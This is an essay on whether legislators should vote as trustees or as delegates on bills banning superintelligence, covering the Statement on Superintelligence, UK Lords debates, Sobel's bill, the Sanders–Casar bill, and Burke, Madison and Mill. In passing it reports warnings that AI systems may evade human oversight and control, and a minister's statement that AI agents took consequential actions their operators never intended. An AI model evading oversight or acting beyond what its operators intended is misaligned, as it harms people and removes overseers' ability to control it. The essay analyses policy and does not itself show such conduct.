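# Trustee and delegate representation in legislative votes on superintelligence

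## The vote and the two views of a legislator's duty

Political theorists distinguish two views of how an elected legislator should vote. One sees the legislator as a trustee, who votes by his or her own judgment of what is right, even against constituents' wishes, and the other as a delegate, who votes as constituents wish or instruct. Edmund Burke defended the trustee view to the voters of Bristol in 1774, and Griffiths recounts in *Free votes* that they voted him out at the next election. Federalists and Anti-Federalists also argued about the two views when Americans were debating their Constitution, according to the educational site Teaching American History.

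Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that substantially outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several campaigns and bills would ban its development, some of them until the public agrees to it. If a legislature is to give or refuse that agreement, its members face the old choice between voting as their constituents want and voting as they themselves think best.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

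The *Statement on Superintelligence* includes public agreement as an explicit condition. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, launched the statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that day that the first signatories included Hinton, an AI pioneer, and the political strategist Steve Bannon. More than 70,000 people have since signed it.

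In one sentence, the text's signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and when there is also "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense". That description fits the first condition better than the second, which would keep a system forbidden for as long as the public did not want it, even if scientists agreed it was safe.

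Definitions of superintelligence vary, and a legislator needs to know which one a bill uses. The Statement's preamble refers to AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the phrase "most cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's bill in the US Congress, has a still lower threshold. It covers systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, along with any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A system could meet that definition well before it outperformed every human at nearly everything, so a legislator who voted for the bill would be voting to forbid more than the Statement's signatories asked for.

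The phrase "strong public buy-in" doesn't specify the procedure, how large a majority counts as strong, or whose public has to agree. The procedure could be a series of opinion polls, a vote in a legislature, a referendum or a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected citizens hear evidence, deliberate and then recommend or decide. The political theorist Hélène Landemore favors an assembly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she wants it to represent humanity as a whole, independent of national governments, so a vote in one country's parliament would not satisfy her.

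How buy-in is measured can decide whether the ban is lifted. Suppose scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely, but 60% of the public still opposes building it, and the legislature, which trusts the scientists, votes 55 to 45 to allow it. If buy-in means majority opinion in the polls, the second condition has failed and the ban should stay, but if it means the assent of elected representatives, the condition is met and the ban can be lifted. A legislature of trustees could easily produce this conflict, while a legislature of delegates could hardly do so if its districts mirrored the country.

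Existing polls do not show what the public would want at that point. In the institute's own US survey, which Hardin reported with the launch, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Because that answer is conditional, it gives a legislator little guidance about what the same people would say once scientists had agreed. A later study found that more than half of US voters opposed companies building such systems, as *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October 2026.

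Some critics regard the Statement's vagueness as a fault. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger thezvi, includes an exchange between the policy analyst Dean Ball and the signatories. Ball objected that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". thezvi, who signed, sees the Statement as a way to make opposition to superintelligence common knowledge, with detailed policy to follow. This is a fair defense of a petition, but it does not help a legislature, which has to pass or reject a particular text by a particular procedure.

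### Three votes and their defaults

A legislature might hold at least three kinds of vote on superintelligence. In a prohibition vote, it decides whether to forbid building it. The other two are authorization votes, in which it decides whether to permit building it, either by lifting an existing ban for everyone or by exempting a particular project from the ban.

The forms differ in their default, meaning the state of affairs that continues if the legislature does nothing. Before any ban exists, building is lawful, and a legislature that never gets round to a vote has in effect let it go ahead. Once a ban is in force, the same inaction keeps superintelligence forbidden. With a single project under a general ban, inaction leaves that project without permission, and a yes covers only that project, so the next developer has to come back and ask again. (If there were no general ban, refusing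 to authorize a project, say one that needed public money, would stop that project and leave everyone else free to build.)

When a motion needs a majority to pass, a tied vote leaves the existing law in place, so the same split of opinion can leave building superintelligence either legal or illegal. The Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, generally takes decisions by a majority of the votes cast. If 100 members voting under such a rule split 50 to 50 on whether building superintelligence is acceptable, a motion to ban it fails and it stays legal. If it is already banned, a motion to lift the ban also fails and it stays illegal.

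Ties are rare, but motions also fail in committee, in a second chamber, by veto, or because the session ends. Each of these leaves the status quo in place, often without a recorded vote that constituents could later hold against anyone. The status quo also affects what a delegate has to do. If most of her constituents oppose superintelligence, she can serve them by doing nothing when a ban already exists, but only by helping to pass one when it doesn't.

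A bill can set different defaults for different kinds of AI. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that a proposal by US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI below that level until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems. The default for superintelligence would be a ban that only a later act of Congress could undo, while the pause on less advanced systems would end without another vote in Congress once the department had issued the rules.

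### Free and imperative mandates

The law can settle in advance whether a legislator must act as a delegate. Under an imperative mandate, voters' instructions bind a representative, and voters may be able to dismiss one who disobeys. Under a free mandate, instructions are not binding. The French constitution of 1791 prohibited the imperative mandate, and the Paris Commune of 1871 revived it. Most representative democracies today use the free mandate.

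A free mandate means that no law compels a member to vote as instructed. She may act as a trustee and follow her own judgment, or she may commission a poll of her district and vote with the majority.

The US Congress, the UK Parliament and the German Bundestag all work under a free mandate, but its legal basis differs. Germany's is the most explicit. Under Article 38 of the Basic Law, the country's constitution, members represent the whole people and are "not bound by orders or instructions and responsible only to their conscience" (translation published by the Bundestag, 2021). The Bundestag applies this to instructions from voters, interest groups, parties and parliamentary groups. Even a member's own promise to resign in certain circumstances is not binding.

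In 1947 Britain's House of Commons resolved that no member may make a contract with an outside body that limits the member's "complete independence and freedom of action in Parliament", according to the UK Parliament record of the debate. The resolution does not stop an MP from choosing to follow local opinion, but nothing compels an MP to do so. During the 2017–2019 parliament a petitioner asked for a law that would make MPs vote with the majority of their constituents. Officials rejected the petition, listed on the UK Parliament's website as *Legislate*, and replied that an MP's vote is "an individual decision for that person". Voters also cannot remove an MP early over a vote, because the *Recall of MPs Act 2015* allows recall petitions only for misconduct, such as an offense that brings a prison sentence or behavior for which the House suspends the member.

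The American position comes from practice and from case law. For about a century, state legislatures often formally instructed their federal representatives on particular votes, but the practice died out (Terranova 2009, *The Constitutional Life of Legislative Instructions in America*). Missouri's voters tried to revive it in 1996 by amending the state constitution to instruct the state's members of Congress to work for a term-limits amendment. They also required ballots to carry the words "Disregarded voters' instruction on term limits" beside the name of any member who failed to comply.

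The Supreme Court struck the measure down in *Cook v. Gralike* (2001). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the historical evidence did not establish a right to give members of Congress legally binding instructions. He gave weight to a 1789 vote in which the First Congress rejected, 41 to 10, a proposal that the First Amendment include a right to instruct representatives. The Court decided the case on the narrower ground that a state may not use congressional ballots to penalize disobedience. Justice Anthony Kennedy added that states remain free to make requests of Congress. A state could therefore formally ask its delegation to vote against superintelligence, but the members could lawfully ignore the request and risk losing the next election.

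In practice, the pressure on a legislator often comes from the party. British whips, who organize a party's votes, cannot legally force an MP to vote a certain way. Officials explained this in 2026 when they rejected another petition on the UK Parliament's website, *Reform the Role of Parliamentary Whips to Strengthen Democratic Representation*. The CDU/CSU parliamentary group, the Christian Democrats in the Bundestag, also leaves its members free to vote as they choose but expects dissenters to warn the leadership beforehand. A member who votes the party line is neither a trustee nor a delegate in the sense used here, unless the member trusts the party's judgment or the constituents elected the party for its program.

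Citizens can also decide a question themselves by popular vote. In a referendum, they vote on a question that a government, legislature or constitution puts to them. In an initiative, they vote on a proposal that citizens have placed on the ballot, usually by collecting signatures. A binding result leaves legislators nothing to decide. If the result is only advisory, they must still choose between acting as trustees and acting as delegates, and the choice is harder to avoid because they cannot claim not to know what voters want.

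### One district, two opinions

Suppose a legislator has read the safety evidence and thinks building superintelligence is now safe enough, but 60% of her constituents oppose it. When their views diverge like this, her vote depends on whether she sees herself as a trustee or a delegate, and on which motion is before her.

| Motion | If it fails | As a trustee she votes | As a delegate she votes |
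|---|---|---|---|
| Impose a ban | Building stays lawful | Against | For |
| Lift a ban | The ban stays | For | Against |
| Authorize one project under a ban | The project stays forbidden | For | Against |

Suppose instead that the legislator thinks building is too dangerous, and 60% of her constituents want it to go ahead, perhaps because they hope for cures or cheaper goods. Every vote in the last two columns flips. As a trustee she votes to impose a ban and to keep one in force, while as a delegate she votes to let building proceed.

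Neither view of representation is therefore the cautious one. While polls show opposition to superintelligence, people who fear it may prefer delegates and people who want it built may prefer trustees, but both would have reason to switch if public opinion changed. An argument for either view should hold whichever side the public takes. Someone who thinks a legislator should defer to a district that opposes building superintelligence, but not to one that supports it, needs a reason for the difference. One possible reason is that a mistaken ban can be repealed, while a mistaken authorization may be irreversible. But that is an argument about the risks of building superintelligence, and it would apply to trustees as much as to delegates.

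### Four standards of comparison

Four standards serve to compare a legislature's assent with a popular vote, and a legislature of trustees with one of delegates.

Deliberation is the exchange of reasons among the people who decide, while they can still change their minds. Roger Sherman appealed to it in a speech to the First Congress, which Justice Stevens quoted in *Cook v. Gralike*. Sherman argued that if instructions bound every member, a man would need only to lay them on the table and "let them speak for him".

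Accountability means that identifiable people must answer to the public for a decision, and that the public can reward or punish them for it. The House of Commons' *The Code of Conduct together with the Guide to the Rules* (2023) adds that holders of public office must submit to the scrutiny this requires. Kennedy worried that state instructions would make it less clear who was accountable, because a legislator could blame the instruction for a bad vote. A popular vote raises a related difficulty because the electorate cannot be removed from office for its decision.

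Information is what the people who decide know about the matter, including how likely the system is to be safe and what effect each possible vote would have.

A decision is legitimate when people, including those on the losing side, have good reason to accept it as rightly made. Legitimacy is the hardest of the four to define, and people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI claim it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that AI needs "legitimate democratic processes" to govern it. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replied that no one had voted for what the companies are building, and that no one would if given the chance.

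## Superintelligence in Congress and the UK Parliament

Members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament have proposed bills that would ban superintelligence with no end date. They have defended these bills mostly with trustee reasons, such as scientists' warnings, national security and the interests of future generations. Some have also appealed to what voters want or what a party promised them, but those appeals usually concern regulating AI in general, which falls well short of a ban.

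### The House of Lords on a moratorium

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the British government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Ten peers, including Hunt, spoke and a minister replied, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record. There was no recorded vote, or division, because the format Hunt used allows only speeches and a reply.

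It was the Lords' second debate on the subject that month. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron had asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He cited the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who had warned of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

Voters do not elect members of the House of Lords, so peers have no constituents to instruct them or vote them out. A peer who doesn't simply follow a party can therefore only be a trustee. The January debate gives some idea of how legislators argue about superintelligence when voters cannot remove them. However, the speakers chose to take part, and Hunt and Baroness Foster both thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support.

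Hunt, Foster, Lord Strasburger, Lord Clement-Jones and the Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium or a ban. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but out of reach while Donald Trump was president, because the United States would not cooperate. The other four opposed one. Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce it and preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. Lord Patel doubted that it would work and noted that AI was already helping researchers study proteins and disease. Lord Stevenson wanted an assurance that the government had no plan to suppress the technology, and Lord Markham objected to a moratorium that only one side observed.

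Hunt relied on warnings from people close to the technology, including the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and had written of a possible "irreversible loss of control". To show that politicians can make rules ahead of a technology, he cited Baroness Warnock's committee on human embryology, which proposed a 14-day limit on embryo experiments when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. Markham instead cited nuclear weapons, which North Korea got even though they require large plants that other states can observe. He expected superintelligence to be easier to hide and its first builder to win everything, so he thought a country that held back would let worse actors build it first.

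Markham argued against one country stopping alone, whereas Hunt had asked for an international agreement. Their main disagreement is over whether states could check one another's compliance. No survey of constituents can settle that question, and trustees with the same evidence can evidently disagree about it too.

The Bishop of Hereford came closest to defending trusteeship itself. He argued that peers bring wisdom and love to a decision as well as intelligence, and "maybe even change our minds as we reflect together". The debate was a poor example of such reflection, since each speaker had about four minutes and nobody announced a change of mind.

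Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium. She said that existing regulators oversee most AI at the point of use, that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and that she could not speculate about further legislation. Clement-Jones had already objected that regulating how people use a system works only while people control it, and that they would lose control of a system more intelligent than its regulator.

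Five days later Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence. Lord Leong answered that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, so if those experts are right, voters may have only one more chance to choose the MPs who will vote on superintelligence.

### Sobel's bill

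ControlAI, which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, has recruited supporters in both Houses of Parliament. Fortune's (2026) report on the campaign quoted Berger's complaint that AI companies are racing toward superintelligence "despite acknowledging that it could pose an existential threat to humanity". By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", and the number later passed 125.

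The group then drafted a bill (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026), and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. His route was the Ten Minute Rule, under which backbenchers (MPs without a government or opposition post) can briefly argue for a bill of their own (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

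ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralize, displace or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system that excelled only at hacking might qualify. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its aims, so even an obedient superintelligence would probably count.

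The draft would make it an offense to intentionally or recklessly work toward such a system in the UK. The maximum penalty would be life imprisonment for a person and, for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. To catch developers who say they never meant to build superintelligence, the draft also lists "precursor skills", including cyberattack and the manipulation of people. If a developer's work materially improves a model's ability in one of these, a court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The draft would separately outlaw AI research that AI systems carry out largely on their own.

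Under Sobel's draft, a developer who deliberately built superintelligence could not argue in defence that it was meant to do good or that the work followed a voluntary safety code. The draft has no expiry date and no procedure for lifting the ban, so ending it would take another Act of Parliament. The Statement on Superintelligence is less strict, because it would end its prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied. Sobel's ban would still stand at that point until MPs and peers voted to repeal it, and each would have to decide how much weight to give the public's consent.

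Some of those members would know things their constituents did not. Under the draft, ministers would have to give Parliament an assessment of the risks before setting rules for developers, and review it at least every six months. They would also have to report to Parliament every year on the international situation, but could put sensitive findings in a restricted annex. Only Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and a few others would see the full emergency plans. This secrecy gives members a reason to use their own judgment, but it also makes that judgment harder for voters to check.

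### The government's refusal

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to seek a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to Stan, they came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Far fewer signed the letter than the 125 or so who had endorsed binding regulation. Some of the rest may not have been asked, since the letter was only days old when Stan counted its signatures, but a ban is also a larger commitment than regulation.

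The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. Its general policy had hardly changed since January, although Burnham had taken office in the meantime. Lord Goldsmith, who had signed the letter, asked what talks ministers were holding with other governments about superintelligence. On 28 September, Lord Wood replied with almost the same sentence about existing regulators that Lloyd had used eight months earlier (Goldsmith and Wood, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

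Stan gave 13 November as the date for the bill's second reading, when MPs debate a bill's principle. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them so little time. MLex says their sponsors often want only to raise awareness. If a bill runs out of time, constituents have no recorded vote by which to judge their MP.

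Other Commons debates have provided no more evidence about trustee or delegate voting. MPs discussed AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where members may not call a vote (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, secured the main chamber's first debate on regulating advanced AI for 19 November 2026 (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Lake wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems and restrictions on what he called runaway machine intelligence. It was a backbench debate, and a motion passed in one expresses the opinion of the House but does not change the law.

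Ministers have accepted much of the campaigners' account of the danger. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Commons that AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators never intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). In a letter to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, he said that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In December he suggested that he was worried about human extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*).

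Burnham went further on 30 November, when he appeared before a committee of senior MPs. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. The prime minister read out a letter from the AI Security Institute, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI systems could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He proposed four principles for international rules: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good.

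None of the four is a ban. But Burnham also wanted countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (quoted in Self, 2026, *Burnham*). Taken literally, that would forbid any superintelligence that people could not control. Burnham and Sobel therefore seem to agree that nobody should build such a system. They differ over whether Parliament should make building one a crime now, before other countries have agreed to do the same.

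### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders announced his plan for a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose one. He argued that if the heads of AI companies admit they are losing control of a dangerous technology, society should not let them make it more advanced. Cappelletti reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill when Sanders and Greg Casar released it on 23 September.

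Sanders and Casar's summary sets a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison for breaking the ban, which they compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The new federal department, advised by a board of AI experts, would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built. The United States would use export controls and international agreements to prevent its development abroad.

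The main objection concerns the bill's definition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has, by the sponsors' own account, the traits that the bill would forbid. The bill's summary covers systems that already match humans across a broad range of tasks, and any that someone could easily modify to do so. It does not specify how broad the range must be, or whether the comparison is with an expert or an average person. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced his plan. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, thought Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI with roughly human abilities. A prosecutor could cite his view as evidence that the bill covers Astra.

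The sponsors presumably meant the ban on superintelligence for systems more capable than today's leading models. The bill would also pause advanced AI, and the pause would have little left to cover if those models already fell under the ban. Still, a developer facing 20 years in prison would want the definition to state that limit.

The bill's wording matters to a delegate as well. Many of the constituents who tell pollsters they oppose superintelligence use a chatbot at work, and they may not want Congress to abolish it. A representative who voted for the bill because of such a poll could give her voters something they never asked for. To avoid this, she would have to read the definition and judge whether it matched what they meant, which would make her partly a trustee.

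Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejects the whole approach. In an essay cited by Gizmodo, he argues that the safest course is to distribute superintelligence widely and let everyone direct it. This addresses the fear that a few people will monopolize the technology, but not Sanders's fear that nobody will be able to direct it.

Gizmodo also called the bill's passage a long shot, "to put it very mildly", under the current administration. A president can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, so a new majority in Congress would not be enough on its own. If the ban became law, the same obstacles would make it hard to repeal. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so superintelligence would remain illegal even if 55 senators and their constituents wanted to lift the ban. A March 2026 bill proposes a moratorium on data centers,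 the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, and only a later Act of Congress could end that moratorium too.

### The reasons legislators gave

The table sorts the main reasons by whether they appeal to the legislator's own judgment or to the wishes of voters.

| Legislator | Wanted | Main reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Hunt | An international moratorium | Warnings from AI companies and the AI Security Institute | Trustee |
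| Lord Markham | No one-sided moratorium | Hostile states or terrorists might get there first | Trustee |
| Alex Sobel, 2025 | A law against pursuing superintelligence | Labour's manifesto promise | Delegate |
| Alex Sobel, 2026 | The same, with a global agreement | National security and scientists' warnings | Trustee |
| Ben Lake | Binding rules on advanced AI | Duty to future generations | Trustee |
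| An MP in Westminster Hall | Regulation of AI | Public demand | Delegate |
| Bernie Sanders | A permanent ban | Companies' admissions that they are losing control | Trustee |
| Andy Burnham | International rules | Advice from the AI Security Institute and others | Trustee |

British legislators' best delegate argument comes from Labour's 2024 election manifesto, in which the party promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel wrote that it was time to deliver on this promise, and that a new law making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal could do so. Opposition peers have used the promise too. During questions on 26 January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), one asked how ministers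 could claim to take superintelligence seriously when they had not even published a consultation 18 months after the election.

Labour's manifesto promised regulation rather than a ban, so it does not settle how an MP should vote on Sobel's bill. A government that introduced a licensing system or compulsory safety tests would keep its promise to Labour voters even if it voted against the bill. The promise does support the complaint that ministers have done too little.

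The appeal to public demand has the same limit. In the Westminster Hall debate, an MP quoted by Parallel Parliament (2025) said the government must "respond to the public demand for regulation" and cited a survey in which 72% of people said they would feel more comfortable with AI if it were properly regulated. Someone who would feel more comfortable with regulated AI could want superintelligence to be built under strict rules or never to be built.

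Lake said before his debate that "we owe it to future generations to act while we still can". Only a trustee can treat the interests of future generations as a reason in their own right, because people who do not yet exist cannot write to an MP or answer a poll. A delegate could give those interests weight only as far as her living constituents cared about them. Concern for future generations does not always favor a ban, since future patients also have a stake in AI's development if Patel is right about what it can do for medicine.

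Expert warnings were the most common reason. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a defense think tank, political leaders have a duty to listen when the scientists building a technology warn that it threatens humanity's existence. It adds that before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated that the explosion was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, whereas today's AI scientists have offered no such reassurance. But a duty to listen doesn't require leaders to do what the experts recommend. Tarassenko also listened to the experts and concluded that a moratorium was unenforceable.

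Some of the most quoted experts also run the companies in question. Hunt cited Dario Amodei of Anthropic on the dangers and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said he would favor a pause if other companies and countries joined it. Their warnings carry weight partly because they run against their commercial interest. Their statements are less helpful on who should decide. Amodei's call in November 2026 for "legitimate democratic processes" could mean either a decision by a legislature or a popular vote.

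A legislator's stated reasons can depend on the audience. Sobel wrote about the manifesto on a website for Labour supporters, but he wrote about national security when he announced his bill in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, a piece aimed at Westminster. There he called superintelligence "a threat actor in its own right". He may well believe both arguments, and so far he has not had to choose between them. Polls show that the public is wary of superintelligence, so a legislator who wants a ban can vote as a trustee and still satisfy people who want a delegate. We would learn which argument Sobel would give up only if his own judgment and public opinion diverged.

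### Pledges and money in the 2026 midterms

Sanders and Casar released their bill six weeks before the November 2026 US midterm elections. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). A campaign is the only time American voters can get an answer from a candidate before deciding whether to elect her.

A pledge works as an instruction because it establishes what the voters were told. A candidate who wins after promising to vote for a ban cannot later claim that her district's wishes were unclear, as she could if the only evidence were an opinion poll. An opponent can also quote the promise at the next election. No court would enforce the pledge, but the old instructions from state legislatures also depended on political pressure.

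A candidate's victory is weak evidence that voters want what she pledged. Suppose she wins 54% of the vote, and one in five of her supporters, or about 11% of all voters, chose her because of the pledge. Her other supporters had other reasons, and some of them may even have disliked the pledge.

A pledge also commits the legislator before the evidence is available. If a candidate promised in 2026 to oppose any authorization of superintelligence, and scientists came to agree in 2028 that it was safe, she would have to break her word or vote against her own judgment. She could instead promise to oppose authorization only until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. But in a vote in Congress, she would have to decide for herself whether they had agreed, so she would again be acting as a trustee.

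Campaign spending raises a different problem for the trustee case, which assumes that a legislator votes according to her view of the merits. Groups backed by the AI industry and groups campaigning for AI safety both spent on the midterms. A legislator who expects a well-funded group to spend heavily against her if she opposes its position has a reason to vote its way that has nothing to do with whether superintelligence is safe. Spending by the other side does not restore her independence, because it gives her a second group to fear.

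Campaign money can change a legislature's decisions without changing any legislator's mind. If a group funds candidates who already share its opinions and enough of them win, every member may vote sincerely and the outcome will still reflect who paid for the campaigns. Rules against bribery do not prevent this, because nobody has been bribed. Legislators who act as delegates offer only partial protection, since the same money can buy advertising that changes their constituents' opinions.

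## Arguments for judgment and for instruction

Most legislators who have spoken about superintelligence relied on their own judgment of the danger, but they rarely explained why that judgment should outweigh their constituents' wishes. Edmund Burke explained to the people who had just elected him why a representative's judgment should outweigh theirs.

### Burke at Bristol

The sheriffs of Bristol declared Burke one of the city's members of Parliament on 3 November 1774. His colleague had just told the voters that their instructions should bind the men they elected. Burke rejected this idea outright in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*.

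Burke began by saying that a representative should give great weight to his constituents' wishes and put their interest before his own. But the representative also owes them his judgment as well as his hard work, Burke argued, and he "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

Burke then argued that legislation is a matter of reason. If it were a matter of will, he conceded, the constituents' will should prevail. But he said it makes no sense to reach a conclusion before the discussion, or to have the decision made three hundred miles from the people who hear the arguments. Finally, he denied that Parliament was a meeting of ambassadors from hostile interests. Bristol had chosen him, but as a member of Parliament he had a duty to the whole nation, even where a local interest suffered.

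In a vote on superintelligence, the argument for trusting a member's judgment applies only if the member has studied the evidence and formed one. Distance from the debate is no longer a good reason to reject constituents' instructions, since they can watch it and read most of the same reports. Timing still is, because a poll taken in March cannot reflect safety tests that a committee hears about in June.

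Burke's argument that members should serve the whole nation supports a member who votes against her district when it has an unusual stake, such as an AI company that employs thousands of people there. But if 60% of the country opposes superintelligence, she can't dismiss that majority's view as local prejudice. The risk would also extend beyond any one nation, so a consistent Burkean might have to consider foreigners too.

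Burke agreed that voters come first on matters of will, and this concession may matter most. Whether people want to live alongside something more capable than themselves is at least partly a matter of will, while whether a system is likely to escape human control is a question for reason and evidence.

According to the introduction to Econlib's edition of Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, by 1780 he had angered so many constituents that he could not win, though he may well have been right on the issues that turned them against him. He withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. A member who authorized superintelligence could lose her seat in the same way, but her constituents would still have to live with the system.

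### Madison and Mill

James Madison defended representation in *The Federalist*, the essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. In No. 10 he argued that an elected body could refine public opinion, and that a large republic would contain too many interests for one faction to dominate easily. No. 63 defends the Senate as a safeguard when passion or the lies of self-interested men lead people to demand something they will later regret. Madison expected the public's considered view to win in the end.

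The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* associates Madison with the delegate view. He called representative government a delegation of power to a small number of citizens and warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". But in 1789 he told the First Congress that members were not obliged to obey their constituents' instructions. He seems to have wanted representatives to be free to use their own judgment, within a system that could survive their bad decisions.

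Madison's case for delay depends on whether superintelligence is already banned. A legislature facing public clamor to lift a ban can wait a year to see whether the enthusiasm lasts, because superintelligence remains illegal in the meantime. But when the public is clamoring for a new ban, the same wait could give a company time to finish building superintelligence. Madison's argument also concerned passing moods, which doesn't describe opposition that persists through several years of polling.

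In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill asked whether voters should demand pledges from candidates. He thought this was a matter of political ethics, because no law can stop voters from rejecting everyone who refuses to promise obedience. His answer was mostly no, because a representative who knows more than his constituents will sometimes disagree with them, and will more often be right when he does. Mill argued that voters who insist on agreement lose the benefit of the ability for which they elected their representative.

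Mill admitted that voters can hardly recognize wisdom without using their own opinions as a test. He advised them to look at a candidate's record, particularly measures that worked and predictions that came true, and at what disinterested experts thought of him. No legislator has a record with superintelligence, and Mill accepted that voters choosing an unknown candidate would put agreement with their own views first.

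John Stuart Mill trusted superior minds enough to want extra votes for educated citizens, a view most people would now reject. But the case for letting legislators use their own judgment doesn't depend on that view. Someone who has spent three months on the safety evidence probably knows more about it than someone who has spent an evening, whatever their schooling.

Mill also allowed two exceptions, and both could apply here. One lets voters demand pledges when their only realistic choices are candidates whose interests are hostile to their own. His example was a poor voter choosing between two or three rich men. A modern equivalent would be a district in which every serious candidate depended on AI companies' money.

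The other exception concerns convictions so deep that people cannot compromise on them. Mill wrote that "a people cannot be well governed in opposition to their primary notions of right", even if those notions are partly wrong. A belief that humans must never build their own successors would surely qualify, but a vague preference for waiting, expressed in a poll, would not. So a legislator who wants to apply this test has to know how strongly her constituents hold their opinion, as well as how many hold it.

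Mill also thought a candidate's disagreement with voters matters more when the vote will be close. Voters could overlook Richard Cobden and John Bright's views on resisting foreign aggression during the Crimean War, when the country overwhelmingly disagreed with them, but could properly reject both men over those views during a later quarrel with China, when the outcome was in doubt. By this reasoning, if a chamber were likely to split 51 to 49 on superintelligence, voters who disagreed with a candidate on the issue would have reason enough to vote against her.

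Mill's trustee also has a duty to tell voters before the election what he thinks and how he means to act. By that standard, a candidate who won't reveal her position on superintelligence has no claim to voters' trust.

### The right to instruct

On 15 August 1789, Thomas Tucker of South Carolina proposed a right to instruct representatives. The First Congress voted it down, but it had able defenders, and the *Debate in House of Representatives* records the arguments for and against it.

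John Page of Virginia argued that the people's right to discuss the common good was worth little if they could not then instruct their representatives. He also argued that the public would stop supporting laws that did not satisfy it. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts saw instruction as one more check, adding to the many that the Constitution already contained because its framers expected officials to go wrong. He also said that people outside politics would send Congress knowledge it could not get otherwise.

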